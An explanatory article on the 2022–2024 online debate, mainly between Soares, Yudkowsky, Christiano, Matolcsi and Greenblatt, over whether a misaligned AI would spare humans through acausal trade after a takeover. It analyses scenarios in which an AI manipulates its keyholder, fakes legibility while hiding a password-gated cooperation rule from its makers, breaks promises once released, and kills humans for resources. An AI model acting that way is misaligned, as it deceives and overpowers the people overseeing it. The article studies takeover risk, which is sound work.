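# Would a Misaligned AI Spare Humans as Part of a Trade? The 2022–2024 Online Debate

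## The dispute and the ideas it uses

Between 2022 and 2024 a small group of AI safety researchers argued online, mostly on the linked forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, about what would happen to people if an AI took over the world. The disputed claim was that a misaligned AI would let humans live after a takeover because someone elsewhere would reward it for doing so. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted, and a takeover is an AI gaining lasting control of the world against human wishes. The reward could come from a human civilisation in a parallel history that kept control of its AI, or from aliens in a distant part of space, and it could be anything the AI wants more of.

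The debate's standard example of a misaligned AI is the paperclipper, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips stand in for whatever odd goal a flawed training process might produce. The example is useful because a paperclipper does not care about people at all, so it would spare them only if that led to more paperclips.

People easily confuse the disputed claim with two others. One is that the AI will turn out aligned, wanting what its makers intended. In that case there would be no takeover, so humans would not need a trade to survive. The other is that the AI will be misaligned but a little kind, and will keep humans around the way some people keep horses that no longer work. Nate Soares (2022) treats kindness as a separate argument in a footnote to *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Some people he had argued with fell back on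 the hope that training, especially among many agents with social problems to solve, would give an AI a general respect for the goals of others. Soares thinks that instilling such respect is about as hard as the whole alignment problem.

The trade argument is separate from the argument that an AI might spare humans because it cares about them slightly, though the debate often mixed the two. When Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them for their resources, Paul Christiano, known for early work on training AI from human feedback, made both arguments in the comments. He wrote that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference about them would decide the matter, and that the decision-theoretic arguments for cooperation are also strong when so little is needed. Soares granted that an AI might well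 care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but expected it to build an optimised facsimile of them instead of leaving the originals alone. That exchange is about what preferences training gives an AI. The trade argument, if it holds, holds even for an AI that cares only about making paperclips, and evidence that AIs would be kind does not support it. The two can still combine, since an AI that cared slightly about people would need to be offered less to spare them.

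### Who argued, and when

The main doubters were Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They wrote the paper on functional decision theory, one of the theories the hopeful side relies on, and much of the dispute is over whether that side has understood the theory correctly. Christiano, Dávid Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the claim seriously. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, also took part.

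- By mid-October 2022, Will Eden had suggested on Twitter that a paperclipper might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds.
- On 18 October 2022, Soares used Eden's tweet as his example of a common mistake, and argued that an AI would get more paperclips by giving humans nothing.
- On 25 October 2022, Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, asked whether these theories might be humanity's "final failsafe". Readers voted the post down to a score of minus seven.
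- In 2023, Soares published the post on indifferent AIs that drew Christiano's objection.
- In late September 2024, Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, attacked one narrow argument, that an AI would leave Earth its sunlight simply because the Solar System is large.
- On 29 September 2024, Matolcsi answered Soares with *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which proposes that humans who keep control of their AI should simulate takeovers and reward the simulated AIs that spare people.

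### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument assumes the reader knows Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment named after the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor sets two boxes in front of you. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box or take both. The predictor has already guessed your choice, and it put the million in only if it guessed that you would take only the closed box.

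Suppose the predictor guesses right with probability p, whichever choice you make. Then, on average:

- the shut box alone brings p × $1,000,000;
- both boxes bring (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking only the shut box is better when 1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. This is the 50.05% that Soares quotes, and it assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the large prize is so much bigger than the small one. In general, the threshold is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one, so with $500,000 in the open box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. The same arithmetic makes the disputed claim tempting, because if an AI gives up little by sparing humans and the reward is large, a fairly weak link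 between sparing them and getting the reward might be enough.

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) reject that calculation and choose the act whose physical effects are best. When you choose, the million is either already in the shut box or not, and your choice can't change that. Let q be the chance that it is there. Taking only the shut box brings an expected q × $1,000,000, and taking both brings $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both whatever q is.

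Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories that includes functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). An LDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box, because the predictor worked out what the agent's reasoning would yield and put the million in the box if the answer was "take one box". LDT is admittedly incomplete, because following its rule exactly requires knowing what would be true if a computation had a different output, and no one has a full account of that. Soares uses the name LDT for whatever the finished theory turns out to be, and regards FDT as his current draft of it.

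Critics think the draft goes wrong well before that gap matters. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, argues that in a variant where both boxes are transparent, the rational choice is to take both, because doing so guarantees you $1,000 more. The review grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while most of those who take both get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares count that against two-boxing, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. The dispute over sparing humans depends less on which theory is correct than on which one a superintelligence would follow. Soares assumes LDT and argues that the hopeful conclusion still does not follow.

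He illustrates this with a parable in which a being called Omicron fills both boxes regardless of what you will do. The LDT agent takes both, which baffles a CDT agent who thought LDT agents always took one. Leaving the $1,000 behind would gain the LDT agent nothing because, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the million does not depend on its choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The same split shows up in a game between two players. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both want paperclips, and the payoffs are in tonnes of them. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

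A CDT agent defects because defecting gets it more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Two CDT agents therefore end up with 1 each. When an LDT agent plays an exact copy of itself, both make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. It cooperates because that gets it more paperclips, not because it likes its copy.

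Soares's test case is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. A cooperate-rock is a player that cooperates whatever the other does, and so gives the other no reason to cooperate. Against the rock, an LDT agent defects and gets 5 tonnes. But Soares also imagines a population in which 10% of players are cooperate-rocks and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates with everyone averages 3. An agent that defects against rocks gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 the rest of the time, since everyone else now defects against it, and averages 1.4. So an LDT agent's treatment of a helpless player can depend on who else is out there and how they would respond. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether the universe holds many such onlookers with enough wealth to matter.

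### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will. Suppose two civilisations are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. The first wants statues to exist anywhere, but its land is better for gardens. The second wants gardens to exist anywhere, but its land is rich in marble. If each works for itself, the first carves ten statues and the second plants ten gardens. If each makes what the other wants, the first plants a hundred gardens and the second carves a hundred statues. But if the first carves its own ten statues while the second keeps the bargain, there will be a hundred and ten statues and no gardens.

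That is a prisoner's dilemma with larger payoffs, and the same reasoning applies. A follower of CDT cheats, since nothing it does at home changes what happens on the other world. Two LDT agents may both deliver if each cares about things it will never see and predicts the other well enough that cheating would spoil the deal. A paperclipper easily meets the first condition, because it values a paperclip in another galaxy as much as one nearby, but most of the difficulty is in meeting the second.

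Many people find the idea suspiciously like magic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on these theories, described it as being able to "write on whiteboards light-years away". Soares replied in his *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that the sense of magic comes from a faulty framing. Nothing travels between the parties, just as nothing travels between two pocket calculators on different planets that both show 56 for seven times eight. Someone who works out what one calculator will show also knows what the other will show.

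### Branches and measure

The trading partners discussed most in this debate are other versions of humanity. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which originated with the physicist Hugh Everett, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own parallel history, or branch. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post asked about nearby branches in which humanity succeeds at alignment. The commenter reasoned that unless success is nearly impossible, those branches should carry roughly as much weight as the ones where humanity fails, and the two could trade.

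That weight is called measure, and it works like a probability in sums across worlds. A photon with an even chance of passing through a half-silvered mirror passes through in branches with half the total measure and bounces off in branches with the other half. Measure sets the exchange rate for a trade. Suppose humans keep control of their AI in branches with measure 0.2, and a paperclipper takes over in branches with measure 0.8. If the paperclipper gives up one planet to spare the humans in its own branches, it loses 0.8 × 1. If the surviving humans turn P planets into paperclips in their branches, it gains 0.2 × P. It comes out ahead only when P is greater than 4.

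Measure is different from credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, so a forecast does not directly give the 0.2. Someone who has never looked up the billionth decimal digit of pi should have a credence of one in ten that it is a 7. But the digit is the same in every branch, so the branches where it is a 7 have either all the measure or none. In the same way, a person might give humanity one chance in four of keeping control of its AI without believing that it keeps control in a quarter of the branches.

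Some of the debaters also consider aliens elsewhere in the universe, or "Tegmark IV", the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically possible world exists. In the discussion under Noosphere89's post, the contest between humans and misaligned AIs at this scale was described as "infinity vs infinity". Counting can't settle it, because two infinities can't be compared without a rule for how much weight each world gets. There is no agreed rule, so claims about what beings in the wider multiverse would trade for are much shakier than claims about branches.

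### The questions to answer, in order

The disputed claim involves six questions. They are in this order because a definite "no" to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Does the AI gain? Something it wants has to depend on whether it spares people, and the humans who built it may have had no way of telling whether it would repay them.
2. What does sparing humans cost? The answer is a share of the reachable universe, the part of space that a civilisation starting from Earth could settle, along with any delay in settling it.
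3. Who can pay? The candidates include humans in luckier branches, aliens, and civilisations that agreed to insure one another.
4. Can the payers find the right AI? Humans who kept control would have to work out what the AI that won elsewhere wanted, and it might have been gold obelisks.
5. Will they pay? They could spend the same planets on themselves, or on rescuing someone else.
6. What does the payment buy? It might be ordinary life on Earth, a small habitat somewhere out of the way, or only a mind-state, a stored scan of a brain from which someone might one day run the person again.

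## Checking whether an AI gains by repaying its makers

In his 2022 post, Soares tests every hopeful story about a paperclipper by asking whether it ends up with more paperclips by sparing people. He kept meeting readers who thought LDT agents were friendly to one another and hoped an AI that reasons this way would show humans some goodwill. He thinks they have misread the theory. People who launch an AI regardless of what it will do are like Omicron, who filled both boxes regardless of what the LDT agent would choose. They have already handed over the universe, so the AI gains nothing by giving part of it back.

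### How much dependence a bargain needs

The arithmetic is almost the same as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an AI has taken over and is deciding whether to give its makers a share s of the reachable universe, as they hoped it would when they released it. Let d be the chance that they would have kept it locked up if it were going to betray them. Let the whole reachable universe have a value of 1.

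- If the AI pays, it keeps 1 − s.
- If it betrays them, it keeps everything with chance 1 − d, and with chance d it never gets out at all.

An AI gains by keeping its promise only when d, the chance that its makers could tell a keeper from a traitor, is greater than s, the share of the universe it promised. If it promised half the universe, that chance must be better than even, but if it promised one star, a tiny chance is enough. An agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) still counts the case where it never gets out, even once it can see that it is out, for the same reason that it takes only one box in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. The rule also gives the 50.05% accuracy threshold in the standard version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor that accurate fills the closed box 0.1 percentage points more often for people who take only that box, and the $1,000 in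 the other box is 0.1% of the $1 million prize.

Onlookers can give the AI a reason to repay its makers even when the makers give it none. Agents in Soares's mixed population did better by cooperating with rocks for this reason, but only a tenth of the players there were rocks. If the share of rocks is r, then with the payoffs used earlier, an agent that cooperates with everyone still gets 3, and an agent that defects against rocks gets 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r. Defecting against rocks therefore does better once r exceeds one half. Soares weights players by their wealth in paperclips, so humans who would hand over half the reachable universe for nothing count as an enormous rock. He doubts that all the aliens an AI might trade with could together offer as much as it would take from the humans. He also expects few aliens to object on principle, since he sees nothing especially virtuous in cooperating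 with a rock.

LDT agents can end up cooperating with a player who gives nothing back. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament*, describes a game that Wei Dai proposed, where 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas without seeing each other's code. The LDT agents can't tell which opponent is the CDT agent, so they cooperate with everyone, and the CDT agent defects against all of them. With the same payoffs, the CDT agent gets 5 every time, while the LDT agents average 2.97, which is still better than the 1 they would get if they all defected. The CDT agent does well only because it is hidden among players whose choices match, and humans would not be hidden in this way from an AI that has taken over Earth.

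### The paperclipper in the box

Soares wrote much of the post as a dialogue with an imagined questioner, who proposes a bargain. A human holds the key to a box with a paperclipper inside. The paperclipper gets nothing if the box stays shut and half the universe if the human opens it, so the questioner thinks the two should be able to make a deal.

Soares's first answer, which he repeats often, is that the AI "hacks through you like butter", finding whatever words make the human open the box. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, a human who can't be manipulated. He thinks such a person would rarely hold the key in practice. A bureaucracy would hold it instead, and would open the box on the grounds that a competitor was close behind.

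Even if we grant the questioner the key as well, the human still has to judge the AI. The human looks at its code, understands some of it, and reasons that it seems to follow LDT, so there is perhaps a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe. The human then opens the box, because an expected quarter of the universe is better than the odds with whatever AI another lab builds next.

Soares says this human is dead. Long afterwards, when the paperclipper has finished settling the universe and starts turning it into paperclips, it can ask whether the human would have acted differently had it been planning a betrayal. The human would not have, because any number of treacherous AIs would have looked the same and been released because of the same 25% argument. In the terms above, d is zero, and betrayal gets the AI twice as many paperclips. The 50% was an honest estimate of how such AIs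 behave, but the human would have made the same estimate whether or not the AI planned to keep the deal, so it gives the AI no reason to keep it. The estimate is also far too high once the AI reasons this way.

The questioner finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence wouldn't find a way to complete a trade that benefits both sides. Soares agrees that the AI has a strong incentive to be legible, meaning that its makers can see in its mind what it will later do. But he argues that it has a stronger incentive to look legible while planning to cheat, and that each argument it makes for its own honesty is another chance to fool them. If its makers mostly can't interpret the numbers that make up its mind, an honest AI can't offer them any argument that a dishonest one couldn't also offer.

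He gives the example of a paperclipper that can edit its own mind. In a part that humans can't read, it adds a rule to cooperate only with those who understand it well enough to know that the password is "potato". The humans see a mind that is complicated but, as far as they can follow it, cooperative. An alien superintelligence reads the whole mind, finds the password, and gets the AI's cooperation. The AI can therefore cheat traders who can't check on it while keeping its reputation among those who can.

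The questioner objects that aliens might refuse to deal with an AI that hides such things. Soares doesn't know how much concealment would be best for the AI. More concealment lets it exploit more gullible species but deters traders who have trouble reading it. If many species release AIs without being able to check them, he thinks the gains from exploiting those species are large, and he would be surprised if alien superintelligences refused to trade because of a little extra complexity.

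### Promises

Soares and Yudkowsky return to the problem in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the companion website to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They suppose that a lab has a young AI that it could still shut down, and that a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and this AI. Both parties would gain from a deal, and the AI might even be able to bind itself to keep its promise. But they argue that the humans couldn't tell an AI that had done so from one that was lying or mistaken about what it would do once it matured.

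They compare the problem to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman asks $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work. This rule works if salesmen treat every customer alike. But if they can spot gullible buyers, and show them the broken cars while selling working ones to mechanics, a gullible buyer can't use the share of working cars on the market to judge the one he is offered. The potato password example has the same problem, which is why the 50% guess was of so little use.

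The AI could offer tools for inspecting its own mind, but the humans would have to know that the tools worked. An AI that isn't very clever may be wrong about how it will reason later, and a very clever one can probably design tools that deceive. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the AI making the promise is in a sense not the AI that will have to keep it. A weak AI trained to talk like an honourable person might keep its deals and sincerely want its successor to keep them, but the book cautiously compares the successor to an adult who feels no obligation to keep a promise made at age four.

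They don't expect a sense of honour to make an AI repay its makers. The usual explanation is that humans feel bound by promises because our ancestors dealt repeatedly with the same people, and evolution could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than a careful calculation of when cheating would be worthwhile. They doubt that AI training would produce the same distaste. Even humans often break promises once they have all the power, as when European settlers broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist, although some rulers have rewarded foreign backers generously.

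Superintelligences might still be able to make deals with each other. In 2014 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published work on programs that read each other's source code before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they share no code and are written in different programming languages. A program that will defect can't get FairBot's cooperation by claiming otherwise.

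FairBot cooperates with anything it can prove will cooperate with it, even a rock marked "cooperate". PrudentBot also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but it defects against certain "suckers", such as the rock. If humans released an AI unconditionally, an AI that followed FairBot's rule would repay them, while one that followed PrudentBot's rule would keep everything and could still trade with other superintelligences. A paperclipper free to choose its own rule therefore has reason to prefer PrudentBot's, unless enough wealthy onlookers would punish it for that.

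### Where the hope came from

Wei Dai, commenting on Soares's post, suggested that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. About fifteen years earlier, Dai and Yudkowsky had argued over Dai's article on how intelligence can be a handicap. In the game it describes, players face random partners in a series of prisoner's dilemmas, and only some results become public. Everyone shuns known cheats. A few smart players can foresee which results will stay secret, and everyone knows who these players are. They cheat in those games, so ordinary players may do better to treat them as cheats from the start, which can leave the smart players worse off for being smart.

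Yudkowsky had replied that truly smart players would anticipate this and cooperate even in secret, because the ordinary players are predicting the output of the smart players' reasoning. Dai thought this implied that a human who understood LDT agents could cooperate with one in a one-shot dilemma. Applied to AI, it would mean that people who couldn't solve alignment should build a misaligned AI anyway, and that the AI should treat them well in return.

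Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly to each other, and wrote that he would have said they coordinate well with each other "(and not so with us)". He explained that he had meant an unintelligent player to be one that couldn't work out which rounds were secret but could otherwise simulate everybody faithfully, and he apologised for the confusion. Dai replied with an old comment in which Yudkowsky was plainly discussing a game between a smart player and a human, Dai himself.

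That old comment partly supports each of them. Yudkowsky wrote in it that such agents win unless others have mistaken beliefs about them, which sounds like a reason to trust them. But he also warned that a human would suffer if the agents calculated that the human was not correctly working out what they would do, because the human's action would then not depend on theirs. Soares later applied this condition to the paperclipper.

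Another commenter argued that building a superintelligence isn't a prisoner's dilemma in the relevant sense, because humanity can't make its choice conditional on what the AI will do. Dai objected to the terminology, saying that the original dilemma was designed so that neither prisoner could see the other's choice, and that Yudkowsky's innovation was the idea that players could still respond to each other through simulation or logical inference. They mostly agreed on the substance. The commenter expected an AI to be eager to trade with people who could reliably predict whether it would reward them, but thought that learning to make such predictions might be harder than aligning it. Dai remembered Yudkowsky as too optimistic about such predictions in the early days, and ended by calling the matter a historical footnote.

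### Rivals, shares and wording

Soares lists three more problems that would remain even if the humans could read the AI's mind. He warns that there would be others he hasn't thought of. He sketched his list in five minutes, and Yudkowsky quickly added two more problems.

The humans would have to see how large a share the AI intended to give them, and refuse to release it if the share was too small. Otherwise it could offer almost nothing.

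The makers would also face competition if another lab were close behind with a similar AI, because that AI could offer the first one a better deal. A commenter who tried to guess Soares's obstacles before reading them gave an example. The boxed AI wants paperclips, the next lab's AI wants staples, and the humans insist on half the universe. The paperclipper can refuse to be legible and stay in its box, on the understanding that the staple-maker, once its own lab releases it, will turn three quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples, leaving nothing for the humans. The paperclipper gets three quarters instead of half, and the staple-maker gets a quarter instead of nothing, since otherwise the paperclipper would have been released first.

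The same commenter found a limit to this, because the rival AI comes later and can't offer whatever the first AI would have reached before it. If the rival is six months behind, the humans can still bargain for a thin shell of extra territory, which the commenter guessed might be worth "a solid galaxy or ten" for the next trillion years. If all humans were perfectly coordinated and the only rivals were distant aliens, they might get a paradise that lasted until the aliens arrived. The commenter saw no remaining obstacle to these smaller bargains, given perfect boxes, humans who can't be manipulated, and the ability to understand an AI that tries to be understood, but called these massive assumptions. Soares similarly concedes that an AI has an incentive to be readable if people really would keep its box shut unless they could see that it would repay them.

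The third problem is specifying what the humans want. Soares imagines that they ask for diamonds and the AI asks what that means. "Four carbon atoms in a tetrahedral pattern" leaves far too much open for a mind that doesn't think in English. "Make me smarter and ask me later" has the same problem, because the humans would have to specify which changes make a person smarter without corrupting their values. Training the AI on examples of good and bad outcomes may not help either. If some of the bad outcomes looked good to the people labelling them, the AI can discover that the labels fit "what humans would call good" better than "good".

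A commenter found this last point puzzling, since a superintelligence would know what people had intended, probably better than they did. The reply was that Soares is asking what the training data points to, which may differ from what the trainers meant. That is a fair answer about training, but in a bargain the AI needs the humans' agreement, so it has a reason to work out what they mean. The commenter who guessed the obstacles would leave the translating to the AI. It would have to teach the humans enough theory to check the contract, and if it complained that this was too hard, they would keep it boxed and ask the staple-maker instead. The humans would still need to be able to tell whether what it taught them was true.

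Soares concludes that people who could verify such a commitment would not need the bargain. They would have to examine the AI's mind and confirm that it will keep its word, that no hidden part of it will later overrule the commitment, and that the commitment is to something good for people. Doing so would already require solving the problem of stating human goals to a machine. A mind that will do good things because of a logical bargain is also harder to verify than one that will simply do them.

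He backs this up with a scheme in which the makers build a superintelligence with whatever goal training happens to produce, say paperclips, and store it on a disk unless it writes the code for a new AI. The makers must be able to check that the new AI will spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the other 99.9% on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. If the paperclipper refuses, they leave it on the disk and try another. Because the AI does the building, the scheme answers the natural objection that checking a mind is easier than building one.

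The commenter with the advance list thought the AIs would hold out for more. Suppose the method could produce any of a thousand AIs with different goals, all equally likely. If each would accept one star, each can expect a thousandth of a star. If they all refuse anything less than half the universe, and the humans give in, each can expect a thousandth of half a universe, so refusing is the better policy for every one of them. Humans would then have to give up much more, but they would still get half a universe from such an AI because they could verify it. Soares says it isn't clear to him whether people could understand an alien mind well enough to bargain with it without being able to build an aligned one, though he leans toward thinking they couldn't.

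### Down to a single star

The questioner finally asks for one star system instead of half the universe. Soares accepts the questioner's figure that this is about 1 part in 10^24 of the resources in the reachable universe. By the rule above, the AI should then give its makers the star system unless it puts the chance that their decision depended on its conduct below about 1 in 10^24. It may be hard for the AI to be that sure.

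He answers "Frankly: yes" and adds that this takes only "75ish" independent coin tosses' worth of evidence. That is slightly low, since two to the power of 75 is about 4 × 10^22 and it takes 80 tosses to pass 10^24, but the five extra tosses make no difference to his argument. He imagines an AI that spends something like a star's worth of resources studying humans, using brain scans and a record of what its makers looked at before they let it out. If they never found the password, that alone is strong evidence.

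The questioner protests that humans must be at least that much more likely to release an aligned AI than a misaligned one. Soares agrees that they probably are, but says this doesn't matter. For example, a lab that rejects every AI it catches lying in tests will release honest AIs more often than dishonest ones. But if this particular AI would have passed the tests whether or not it meant to repay humans later, the tests give it no reason to repay them. It has a reason only if the decision about this AI, with exactly this code, depended on what it would do. He also grants that humans' chance of making such a judgement successfully might be above 1 in 10^24. But success would leave evidence, so in the usual case, where humans failed, the AI can see that they failed.

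The coin-toss figure relies heavily on the assumption of independence. More brain scans can show more precisely what the makers looked at, but not what it takes for one decision to depend logically on another, which is the part of LDT that nobody has finished. One commenter suspected that this question has no single right answer. One AI might see itself as logically linked to anything that reasons even roughly as it does, another only to near-exact copies of its own code, and both views could be stable. An AI that saw such links everywhere might never get d down to 10^-24. The commenter didn't think this would help people, however, because nobody would know which way the link worked, and influencing the AI would be like shuffling a deck that was already random. Humans gain only if release depends specifically on payment. Soares offers his own confidence on this point as a guess.

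He also admits that the AI may not value resources in proportion to their amount. Its goal might be something like protecting a reward signal, to which the last star adds very little. He agrees that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He concedes that his numbers could be wrong and that humans might end up with a few kilograms of matter to run their minds on, but he still guesses they get nothing.

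In a comment on the post, Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Soares that decision theory won't get people a large share of the universe. But he said the post doesn't refute the claim he thought it was attacking, that a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want. Soares argues at length about humans getting half the universe, and Greenblatt thinks that when Soares returns to tiny shares, he almost admits they are plausible.

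If the AI could gain only through its makers' decision to release it, Soares's answer would also cover a request for a trillionth, since he thinks the AI can rule out even a much smaller chance that their decision depends on whether it repays them. But onlookers might also reward the AI for repaying. An AI that defects against a rock gains only what the rock would have kept, so if people ask for a planet, onlookers need to offer only a little more than a planet is worth to the AI. Soares replies that all the aliens together would not offer half the reachable universe, but that doesn't rule out such a small offer.

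## Estimating what it would cost an AI to spare humans

A trade to spare humans must offer the AI more than it would lose by sparing them, and that loss depends on how much the other side asks for. The requests discussed so far range from half the reachable universe to a single star. Earth alone would be a smaller request, but sparing it may also delay the AI's settlement of space, and the AI could lose far more from that delay than from giving up the planet.

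### Earth's sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky estimates how much of the Sun's light an AI would give up by letting Earth keep its daylight. He assumes that the AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light, and leaves a hole for Earth. Earth has a radius r of 6,400 km and is d = 150 million km from the Sun. It blocks an area of πr² out of a sphere of area 4πd², so the AI would lose r²/4d², or about 4.5 × 10^-10, of the light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence won't spare Earth this light, just as Arnault won't send you $77 even though he could easily afford to.

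Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Solar System is little reason to expect an AI to spare humans. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI that wanted people alive could support them even in a much smaller system. An AI that didn't care about them would do slightly better by capturing the sunlight that would otherwise reach Earth.

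He also doesn't think that people could earn the $77 by working for the AI. He compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77, which would require that Arnault couldn't get one for less elsewhere. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them makes everything with less labour. But the law assumes that both populations continue to exist. It doesn't guarantee that a worker's output is worth more than the worker's upkeep, and many horses were sent to glue factories once there were cars.

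Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or around 0.06% of his fortune. That is over a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Defenders replied that he gives to causes he has chosen. If he gave away $77 at a time, the equivalent of Earth's sunlight, his money would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend it on. One commenter imagined a future GPT-100 asking why humans should get an Earth when GPT-99 and all its other predecessors would want one too. Another answered that humans already exist, so the AI has to choose what happens to them. That argument helps if the AI has some slight preference about the choice. If it has none, Yudkowsky's narrow point holds, and someone else would have to offer the AI something worth as much as the sunlight.

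But the 4.5 × 10^-10 is a share of one star's output, which would be negligible to an AI that expects to settle billions of galaxies. The hole matters most at the start, when the AI has only the Sun. If the AI needs a century of the Sun's full output to build and launch its probes, leaving the hole would delay the launch by about a second and a half.

### The cost of starting late

Other ways of sparing people could take much longer. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi grants that the fastest way to settle the universe may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought the by-products of rapid industrialisation were a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

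An AI that starts expanding into space later can reach fewer galaxies, because the universe is expanding. Matolcsi takes his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. These figures imply about 15 billion reachable galaxies. At 100 billion stars each, one star would be closer to 1 part in 10^21 of the total than the 1 in 10^24 that Soares accepted, but either fraction is tiny compared with the loss from a year's delay.

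If aliens were expanding towards us, an AI would lose more by delaying, because they would take whatever it was late to reach. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have conquered Earth by now. He concludes that a year's delay would make the AI lose at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach.

That bound is slightly too low. Suppose the AI's probes travel at nearly the speed of light and would fill a sphere with a radius of R light years. If they leave t years late, they miss an outer shell t light years thick. The shell's volume is about 4πR²t and the sphere's is 4πR³/3, so the fraction lost is 3t/R. For a one-year delay and a radius of 100 million light years, that is 3 in 100 million. Matolcsi's figure is 1 in 100 million, which omits the factor of three. If the aliens expand just as fast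 and the two sides meet halfway, both the shell's thickness and the radius are halved, so the fraction stays the same. It falls if the aliens are further away or on only one side. Ord's figure fits the same formula with a radius of 15 billion light years, close to cosmologists' limit for how far a traveller leaving now could get.

The factor of three does little damage to Matolcsi's case, because he thinks people could raise one part in ten million of their resources for such payments, still about three times the corrected cost. On one scale, with the millionth to a trillionth that Greenblatt thought an AI might spend on people, the figures look like this:

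| What the AI gives up | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| Half of everything | 0.5 |
| Top of Greenblatt's range | 10^-6 |
| One year, with aliens 100 million light years away on all sides | 3 × 10^-8 |
| One year, with no aliens | 2 × 10^-10 |
| One month, with no aliens | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Bottom of Greenblatt's range | 10^-12 |
| One star | 10^-24 to 10^-21 |
| Earth's sunlight | less than 10^-30 |

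Greenblatt's range covers very different outcomes. With no aliens nearby, an AI willing to use a millionth of its resources on people could wait 5,000 years. At a trillionth, it could wait less than two days, which might leave time to scan some brains but probably not to industrialise gently. With aliens 100 million light years away, an AI willing to use a trillionth could wait about 17 minutes.

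Any estimate of the delay is a guess. Christiano put the delay nearer a month than a year, and the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He added that the delay should be hours or days on the views common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he finds implausible. If an AI can rebuild the world's industry in a week, being careful with Earth can't delay it for long.

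Matolcsi doubts that every AI would mind the delay. A sensible one might spend a long time making sure it could control its probes before launching any, and could build its factories on Mars in the meantime.

Soares had suggested another way that killing people could save time, which was for the AI to burn the biosphere for energy. By his rough recollection, the biosphere holds about ten times as much energy per square metre as a day's sunlight delivers. But the AI would gain those ten days of sunlight only once, and a finished Dyson sphere would collect as much energy in under a thousandth of a second. Christiano called the gain a rounding error compared with what the AI would give up by keeping Earth habitable.

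### While the AI could still lose

These estimates assume that the AI has already won. Habryka first argued, in the comments on Matolcsi's post, that an AI that gave up Earth as a base would lose a non-trivial fraction of the future. When others cited Christiano's estimate, he allowed that the loss might be small for an AI sure of victory, though he still thought it too large to be worth accepting. He said much of the loss comes from the risk to that victory, because during each year the AI left Earth alone, someone could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could strike.

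An AI that stands to lose the whole reachable universe should treat an extra 3-in-100-million chance of losing it as equal to a year's delay, even if aliens are at Matolcsi's minimum distance. In 2023, Soares made the related point that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks taking them apart would be easier than watching them all.

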